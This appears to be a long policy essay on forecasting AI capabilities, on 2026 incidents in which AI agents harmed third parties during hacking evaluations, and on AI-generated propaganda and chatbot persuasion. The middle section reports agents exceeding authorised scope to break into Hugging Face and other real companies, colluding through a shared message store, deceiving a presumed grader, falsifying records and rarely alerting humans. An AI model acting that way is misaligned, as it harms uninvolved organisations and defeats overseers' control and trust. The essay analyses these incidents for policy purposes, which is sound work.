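This ought to help forecasters, because developers can estimate a large model's loss in advance. But forecasters also need to know the threshold, and the obvious way to find it is to train a model that crosses it. Loss can also be misleading. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained two copies of a model further on Basque text, one of them with some English mixed in. The copies became almost equally good at predicting Basque, but only the one trained with English suddenly improved on the Basque tests.

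Berti and colleagues name other tasks on which performance jumps even when models get partial credit, such as questions about chemical elements and translation from French. The translation result is weaker evidence than it looks because it was measured with BLEU, a score for overlapping phrases. Schaeffer and colleagues had found in simulations that BLEU can fall sharply when a model's error rate rises only a little.

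Chance during training may explain much of why capabilities seem to appear suddenly. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models of the same size with the same data can turn out differently. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when researchers repeated the training many times, the results fell into two clusters, one of models that learned the task and one of models that didn't. The clusters remained when researchers measured performance on a continuous scale. According to Berti and colleagues, the chance that a model learned the task rose smoothly with its size.

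Suppose, for example, that this chance is 10% for a small model, 40% for a medium one and 70% for a large one. A developer who trains one model of each size might easily see two failures and then a success, which would look like a sudden jump. Another might succeed with the medium model and see the jump earlier. Both would be describing their own models accurately. It is uncertain how much of this applies to the largest systems, because nobody can afford to train hundreds of copies of a leading model and the researchers worked with small networks and language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

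This might also explain why large surveys show no jumps. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 5,000 publicly listed models in which none of twelve benchmarks had a sharp threshold. Averages over thousands of models would look gradual even if many individual models learned the skill abruptly.

Other researchers have looked inside the models. One team in the survey found a chain of components that handles abstract patterns, for instance by recognising that "cat, dog, cat" and "red, blue, red" have the same form. Larger models from three families had it, while the four GPT-2 models, which are smaller and older, lacked a robust version of its first stage and did badly on the task. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model changed abruptly together during training, which is hard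 to explain by a single badly chosen score.

Researchers who want this kind of evidence are using a stricter definition of emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, take it from physics and biology, where something emerges if a simpler description of the whole can replace a detailed description of the parts. An engineer can describe water by its pressure and flow without tracking each molecule. This doesn't require anything to happen suddenly. They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

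- A larger system organises itself in a new way that allows a simpler description.
- It goes through a rapid change, such as a phase transition.
- It uses compressed representations of what it has learned.
- It discovers new building blocks for encoding regularities.
- It can use what it learned from one task to do others.

By this standard, even a steep rise in test scores can't show that an ability is emergent. Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they describe as doing more with less. A pocket calculator is very capable but not intelligent, and they think language models show emergent capability at best.

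Their definition is better than Wei and colleagues' for scientists who want to understand what a model has learned. But it is less useful to regulators, because a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if it worked like a huge collection of calculators.

### How well do forecasts do?

If most progress were smooth, forecasters should be able to predict a large model's performance from the results of smaller ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 of them (39%). On some of the other 28, performance jumped suddenly. On others, it got worse as the models' loss improved, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or was too noisy for a trend to be visible.

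Small changes to an experiment could also alter the pattern. On a test of common sense, performance went up and down in one study and followed a clean curve in another that used some of the same training data. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues think better methods might overcome these difficulties. They compare the problem to training neural networks, which used to be unreliable and is now routine.

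Some research suggests that a model's performance can be forecast from earlier results. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier test results and detailed information about its losses. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tests forecasts of later benchmark results from earlier ones, and finds that forecasts are better if they account for when the earlier results came in. A simple average of past scores ignores this timing.

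The forecasts that Berti and colleagues survey have a mixed record. A predictor trained on a large set of past BIG-Bench results explained more than 95% of the variation in performance, but it was less accurate for unfamiliar combinations of models and tasks, and for emergent abilities. Another team trained small models on a task to estimate when larger models could do it without that training. The estimates worked only for models up to about four times larger. OpenAI said it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with less than a ten-thousandth as much computation, but it did not disclose the method and acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

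A small average error is less reassuring in safety than in product development, because a forecaster can be accurate on 65 tasks and badly wrong on the one that involves hacking. All these methods also need a test for the ability they forecast, so they can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### How fast is progress over time?

AISI's hacking results show how quickly a forecast can become outdated, even with good tests. Until April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level exercises. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

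AISI also estimates how long a task models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it's unclear whether these results mark the start of a faster trend.

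The difference between 8 months and 4.7 months matters a lot for planning. Suppose a government needs two years to strengthen its hospitals' computer systems. In that time, task length would grow from 16 minutes to about two hours on the slower trend, or about nine hours on the faster one. AISI doesn't treat its curve as a prediction.

The measurements have other weaknesses. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and for most tasks AISI uses estimated times rather than timing people. The newest models complete nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test can no longer measure these models well. On the other hand, AISI limits how much computation the models can use, which makes them look less capable than they are. It also finds a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, so the rapid growth doesn't seem to be specific to one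 set of hacking exercises.

A skill that doubles every few months improves smoothly, without sudden jumps, but it can still improve faster than people prepare for it.

### The 2024 forecast about reasoning

When the University of Bath announced its joint study with Darmstadt in August 2024, it said that as language models grow, they will probably use more sophisticated language and follow detailed prompts better, but are "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills".

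Soon afterwards, developers began to release reasoning models, which they train further by reinforcement learning. Typically, the model works through problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model also uses more computation before it responds. Berti and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions, higher than human experts. They question the relevance of the Darmstadt and Bath findings because of models like this.

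A model may do well on exam questions partly because it has seen similar ones in training. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, is meant to reduce this advantage. Each puzzle has a few examples of one grid of coloured squares turning into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026.

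The forecast is defensible as science, because Bath was talking about models getting bigger, and much of the improvement came from a different kind of training. But the announcement also said that developers could go on deploying language models "without safety concerns". A government that relied on this advice would have been unprepared for the reasoning models, however they came about.

Another defence is that the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come with worked examples, so solving them could count as in-context learning. If so, the Darmstadt and Bath theory could still be right, but in-context learning would include much of what most people call reasoning, and the claim that a model can do nothing else would be much less reassuring.

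Whether the models really reason is a serious scientific question. Krakauer and colleagues would want to know how a model gets its answers before calling it intelligent, and irrelevant details in a problem have confused models that otherwise seemed good at arithmetic. But showing that the models don't reason would do little to make the forecast a better guide to danger, because Mythos Preview can complete AISI's simulated network attack whether or not it understands anything. AISI says that its simulated attacks require sustained planning, and in 2024 Tayyar Madabushi named reasoning and planning as the hazardous abilities that people feared larger models might acquire.

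The forecast therefore looks wrong if its words are taken in their ordinary sense. The GPT-3 developers also expected too little in their guess about Word in Context, as did AISI in its estimates of doubling times. Three examples can't show that forecasters usually make this mistake, since a new model is less likely to expose an expert who expected too much. They do show that a confident forecast from people who study language models is not enough to justify not preparing for a danger.

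### Which kind of surprise matters for policy?

There is a case for preparing for dangerous capabilities as long as one could arrive before the safeguards do, whether or not abilities jump suddenly with scale. This can happen if progress is fast and forecasts are imprecise, and the evidence for both is considerably stronger than the evidence for sudden jumps.

Policy on fake news needs none of the three claims, because language models can already write it.

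Suddenness does matter for safety testing. If an ability can go from absent to strong between one model and the next, a developer can't rely on tests of the smaller model and should test the larger one during training as well as before release. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that claims of a sudden jump are stronger if the jump remains when researchers change the scoring, the selection of questions and the prompts, and if they can find a mechanism behind it. That is a reasonable standard for a scientific journal, but a regulator who waited for this much evidence could act too late.

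People who think abilities grow smoothly sometimes conclude that governments can wait. This is reasonable if warning signs would appear early enough for governments to prepare and somebody is watching the right measurements. For hacking, this monitoring means requiring developers to report how far a model gets through an attack as well as whether it finishes, and to repeat the tests with larger computing budgets and after each update.

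Early warning also means acting on partial results. Suppose a law had required extra protection once a model could complete half of AISI's simulated attack on average. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, would have triggered it by completing an average of 16 steps. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the whole attack, on 7 April, so the law would have given about two months' warning. Giving hospitals a year or more would require a much lower trigger, and the government would have to act while the best models were still failing at most of the attack.

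## Do AI systems cause harm that nobody asked for?

In its 2024 announcement, the University of Bath also called the fear that a model will do something unexpected and dangerous "not valid". Whether a model will do so is a separate question from whether its abilities appear suddenly. A model could become unexpectedly good at hacking and still hack only what people told it to. According to the Darmstadt and Bath theory, a model follows its prompt, so an AI system that did harm outside its instructions would be evidence against the theory.

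In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed cases that may count as harm nobody asked for. All three had been testing how well AI agents could hack, and the agents unexpectedly targeted real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone and without open internet access.

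METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the agents' messages and chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Statements about what the agents believed or wanted are based on this text.

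About 1,200 agents found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. By 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The trouble started with faulty tests. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. The first message on the main board came from an agent that had concluded this about its own task and asked for ideas. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

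Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym, and inferred that a grader would check the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. They set out to fool this grader, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have cheated just by submitting the flags they already had.

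The agents did real damage to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process the company's datasets, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also broke into a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. Nobody had chosen these targets, unlike in the espionage that people carried out with Claude Code.

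Many of the agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, but carried on because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. One agent did refuse to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, on the grounds that it would manipulate a person. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

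The findings about motives should be read with some caution. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They report that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important without a note. The basic facts of the break-in are better established, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

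### Anthropic's three cases and AISI's test

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Claude's behaviour was more excusable than that of OpenAI's agents because Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

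The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional one. It took passwords and similar credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
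- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public website, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. Early on, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
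- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

AISI had a similar experience between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement. The institute tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to its technical report as quoted by Willison (2026).

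So AISI's case is evidence that the agents attempted harm, but not that they caused any. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, so it is also less clear that they disobeyed anyone. A human security tester would know without being told not to attack strangers, but expecting good sense is different from giving an instruction. Even so, the testers had not expected anything this severe. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI as seeing "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours".

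### How common and how serious is it?

AISI's agents misbehaved in about 8% of runs, and Anthropic found unauthorised access in about 0.004%, or one run in 23,500. These rates differ by a factor of about 1,900, but they measure different things. AISI counted failed attempts in two challenges with open internet access, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins across every run in which Claude might have got online. The gap is therefore not evidence that Anthropic's models are safer, and one of them was responsible for most of AISI's cases.

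Neither number is a rate for ordinary use, because most customers don't ask an agent to hack anything and the products they use have more safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software from its commercial products. This result is encouraging, although it comes from the company that sells those products. Whether the reduction is enough depends on how many tasks people give to agents. If precautions lowered a rate of 1% to 0.01%, a million comparable tasks would still produce about 100 incidents.

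The small number of reported incidents also doesn't show that ordinary use is safe, because harm can go unnoticed. Anthropic says that the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler commented that the first two companies' disclosures did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical, which seems about right. AISI's report adds a third tester, but the models it tested were developed by the same two companies.

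None of this was a catastrophe. Nobody is known to have died, and Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. It was also not loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term, because people regained control. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to copy itself elsewhere. The OpenAI agents worked hard to deceive what they thought was an automated grader, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, though most of these were small tests of the technique. But the investigators saw only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people.

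However, OpenAI had poor control over its own systems for a while. On 19 July, agents in its test environment gained administrator control of part of the company's cloud computing. This set off an alert, which led OpenAI to the evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. That attack had ended nearly a week earlier.

### A machine that did what its training rewarded

Sceptics can explain all this without assuming that an AI system has a will of its own. The Breakthrough Journal essay made a version of this argument, and OpenAI's technical report contains much of the evidence for it.

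OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of its training also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site that had no way of setting the time. The agent took control of the computer and changed the time, which training also rewarded. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the model.

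The essay also blames the impossible tasks, the huge computing budgets and the missing safeguards. OpenAI's data support the point about budgets, since agents that had more time to work were more likely to end up on the message board. On this account, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were repeating a habit from training in a place with weaker security. An agent that writes about helping its "peers" may just be imitating the way people write about cooperation. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic likewise saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

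The sceptics can also point to several occasions when people could have prevented the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting online without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the package store in the same way, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that someone had taken over the store with administrator powers. OpenAI repaired the store and restarted the tests two days later, and by 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

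This account of how the attack happened is persuasive, and OpenAI largely agrees with it, calling the incident an "outlier scenario" that required several unlikely things to go wrong together. The theory that the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, which Pinsent Masons attributes to some commentators, is less persuasive. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and AISI has no models to sell.

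### Why the missing will may not matter

People who want policy to prepare for dangerous capabilities need only show that an AI system can take harmful action outside its instructions and that its developers may fail to foresee or stop it. They don't have to show that the agents had a will. A guard dog whose owner rewarded biting can injure the postman without having a grudge against him.

The agents can also be called misaligned even if their training explains their behavior. Researchers who worry about misalignment have long expected badly chosen rewards to be one of its causes, and rewarding cheating by mistake, as OpenAI did, is an example. OpenAI's own *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

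The test setting is a better objection, but the early signs did not come from hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent in training couldn't open some linked files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to break into the package store to get online. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file from a protein database left a note asking other agents for it. These cases show that an agent can start looking for forbidden routes when it can't get a file it needs for routine work. Both were still training exercises, so they don't show how often this happens in an office.

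The reply is weakest for the run in which Anthropic's research model stopped by itself, since the model had good reason to think its target was imaginary. It is stronger for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it recognised a real company, and strongest for the attack on Hugging Face, because the ExploitGym instructions clearly allowed the agents to use only the specified weakness.

A defender of the Darmstadt and Bath theory could say that the agents were following prompts. Their task was to get the flag, and once they had found the board, other agents sent them requests and assignments, which METR thinks they may have taken as instructions. This might make their behavior consistent with the theory, but it would undermine the reassurance that Bath drew from it. One of Tayyar Madabushi's critics on the forum had pointed out that AI systems can prompt each other. If so, a model can follow its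 prompts faithfully while no human controls it.

The study's results may still be correct for the older models it tested, which lacked these agents' tools and later training, but "not valid" was wrong as a general assurance about AI systems. The harm so far has been modest compared with a pandemic or a war. However, OpenAI has since rated a newer model "Critical" for hacking, and the same behavior in a more capable system could do more damage.

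### What policies would have protected Hugging Face?

If OpenAI had sealed its test environment perfectly and changed nothing else, the agents would still have tried to cheat, but Hugging Face would have been safe. For someone who blames poor containment, that comes close to solving the problem. The natural policy is then a security standard for anyone who tests advanced agents, including government bodies such as AISI. It would cover isolated networks, live monitoring and someone with the authority to stop a test. OpenAI says it is making similar changes.

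If the model's training is to blame, a sealed laboratory protects outsiders only while the model stays inside. Companies build agents to connect them to email, websites and other people's software, and a customer's office can't be isolated from all of these. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

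If OpenAI had instead left the weak security in place but noticed and corrected the cheating during training, the agents might have reported that their tasks were impossible, and Hugging Face might again have been safe. This supports limits on training. A regulator could require developers to monitor for unauthorised actions during training and to pause a run if these become too frequent or serious. OpenAI says it is introducing its own thresholds for intervention.

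Sceptics also have good reason to support such limits, because rewarded cheating is part of their own explanation. But the limits are hard to apply because, as OpenAI points out, finding a shortcut is sometimes exactly what a user wants. A developer who penalises everything the monitor catches could also teach the model to evade the monitor.

Liability matters under either reading, but the best rule may depend on which is right. Under a negligence rule, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and the alert of 27 June would be obvious evidence to start with. A negligence rule may be enough if the main cause was bad security. But if the main cause was a tendency that nobody yet knows how to train out reliably, a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still harm a third party. That strengthens the case for strict liability, under which the developer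 pays for the damage however careful it was. Either rule works only if victims find out what happened. In Anthropic's case, the targets learned of the break-ins because the company investigated and told them, so a duty to report incidents would probably have to come first.

Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, search their training data and test what happens when developers leave parts of it out. If the behaviour disappeared after a few badly designed exercises were removed, this would favour the sceptics' view that it was an unusual and fixable mistake. If it kept coming back, stronger limits on training would be easier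 to justify. Studying the attack on Hugging Face in this way would mean running the research model again, but OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it as a precaution.

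## How much harm AI-generated fake news does

Tayyar Madabushi's warning about fake news is based mainly on how cheaply language models can write it. A false story can affect an election only if it reaches people, some of them believe it, and the belief changes something they do, such as how they vote. The effect also has to last until election day.

Researchers have mostly studied these stages separately. They have good evidence that AI makes propaganda easier to produce, and that chatbots can change political opinions in experiments. They know much less about what happens when propagandists use AI on people outside experiments.

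### How a million readers can become 3,000 votes

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a false story reaches 1,000,000 voters. Of these, 30% are open to persuasion on the subject, and the story changes the minds of 2% of that group. By election day, half of the people who changed their minds have changed back, which leaves 3,000 (1,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 × 0.5).

Now suppose the propagandist replaces the story with a chatbot that argues with each voter individually, but only 1% of the voters who get its first message are willing to talk to it. If everything else stays the same, the chatbot changes 30 votes.

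| | False story | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Read the story or hold a conversation | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Open to persuasion (30%) | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| Change their minds (2%) | 6,000 | 60 |
| Still agree on election day (half) | 3,000 | 30 |

The chatbot can't make up for this by arguing better. Even if it convinced all 3,000 persuadable people who talked to it, only 1,500 would still agree on election day, half the story's total. Cheaper writing changes neither column unless the propagandist uses the savings to reach more people or find out which stories work.

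Three thousand votes would be only 0.03% of 10 million, but they could decide a close local election, especially if they all moved from one candidate to her only rival, which would change the margin by 6,000. Some of the changed votes will cancel out, because rival campaigns are also trying to persuade people.

### What AI changes about production

Propaganda used to need a lot of staff. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400, who published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Their posts reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, and researchers still debate their effect.

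The best evidence of what AI adds comes from DC Weekly, a website with fictional journalists that looked like an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, it mostly copied articles from other sites, often changing little except the name of the source. Then it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them. The operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including a note that the article took a cynical tone about NATO and the US government.

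Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used the switch as a natural experiment. They collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023 and compared those from before and after 20 September. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used a busier period as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the operators hiring more people, and they don't know what the articles cost to produce.

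The site also covered a wider range of subjects after the switch. It had depended on a few highly partisan sources, but now the operators could take an ordinary news story, or one from Russian state media, and have the model give it the slant they wanted. Leaked notes suggest that they also used AI to score articles by importance, presumably to help choose which ones to publish.

Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 American adults to find out whether quality suffered, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible with both sets. So AI gave the propagandists more articles that were about as persuasive as the old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor said in March 2023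 that they had seen no prominent case of anyone using language models for disinformation, and DC Weekly became one about six months later.

In a campaign that OpenAI named "Sneer Review", Chinese operatives used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party. They then used it to write a long article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025). The research groups Reset Tech and Check First counted 587 different items that a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload produced in eight months, most of them with help from AI tools, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*.

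Graphika, a company that analyses social media, studied nine influence operations and found that all of them were using more AI. But large state-sponsored campaigns often use it badly, according to an NBC News report, *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025). Reports from AI developers are incomplete, because developers can see how people use their services but not how people use open models on their own computers.

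Lower costs may help newcomers most. An investigator at the detection firm Alethea said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI makes it cheap enough for many more firms to sell influence campaigns. By then, three US government agencies had cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations. The known cases are probably an undercount, because there are more sellers and fewer people looking for them.

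### Getting anybody to read it

Sceptics doubt that producing more misinformation matters much. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that demand limits how much of it people consume. False stories were already cheap to make and free to read, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small group of very active users consumes most misinformation. They tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they can already find as many false stories as they want.

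People also have limited time to read, so if the number of false articles doubles, most of the new ones will compete with the old ones for the same attention. AI can help reliable news outlets as well. Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that, because people see so much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news for its overall effect to favor misinformation.

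This seems to explain well why 2.4 times as many articles need not mean 2.4 times as many readers. But most of the evidence comes from wealthy democracies with plenty of competing media, as the three writers acknowledge. The argument also concerns average readers, and a propagandist may need only one influential person to repeat a story.

Most of DC Weekly's articles were probably there to make the site look genuine, while its operators used it to spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated the yacht story on social media. A politician with a large following can spread a story much further than another thousand unread articles can, though the articles may have helped convince the politicians who repeated this one that the site was real.

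Propagandists may also be able to reach people through other companies' chatbots. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time. Somebody who would never visit a Pravda site might still believe the same claim from an assistant they use every day. The 33% comes from an audit of the network's claims, though, and most questions people ask chatbots have nothing to do with Russian propaganda.

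### Changing minds in a conversation

Critics of AI-made propaganda can find their most worrying numbers in experiments on persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted average agreement by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6.

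Someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees, but less strongly, so a shift of ten points doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. These figures imply that the message alone shifted opinions by about seven points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one point. The comparison isn't exact, because people have firmer views about candidates than about many policies. But the gap suggests that some of the large effects come from the experiment itself, in which people are paid to take part and actually read the messages.

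There was less support for two common fears, that personalisation and greater computing power would make these systems much more persuasive. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points on average, so personalised propaganda may be less dangerous than many people expect. A tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points. Extra training for persuasion could do more, even for a small open model that can run on a laptop. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most convincing, and used it to choose the small model's replies. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist with modest resources might therefore be able to avoid the leading companies' models and their safeguards.

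The most persuasive models also made more false claims. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that about 30% of claims would be inaccurate with the most persuasive combination of methods.

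The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more convincing. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it told more falsehoods but didn't become significantly more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggested in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a speaker who needs an enormous number of facts will eventually run out of good ones. This makes misuse harder to distinguish from malfunction, since a campaign that asks a chatbot only to be convincing may still spread false claims.

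### Candidates and professional persuaders

Voters are harder to persuade about a presidential race. Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans each talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations lasted about six minutes and increased support for the chatbot's candidate by around two or three points out of 100. Rand told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though larger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

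People who had opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted the most, but published accounts differ on the direction. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, while Science News reports that Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump.

The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where opponents moved by about ten points. Rand said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that when the researchers asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day, about one in ten in those two countries had switched, compared with one in 25 in the United States. He added that intentions aren't the same as votes. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to the journal's press release, so it's unclear how people would react to a chatbot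 that hid its purpose. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems did 4.6 points better. After eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, the debaters who returned were still about four points behind.

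Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The AI systems replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false.

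This gives less reason to hope that voters will spot the lies. But it also suggests a limit, because a chatbot whose advantage comes from writing 300 words at a time may lose it with people who only glance at their phones.

### Do people act on it, and does it last?

The 2026 team also tested whether AI could change what people do. They gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7p, and AI increased it by 21p.

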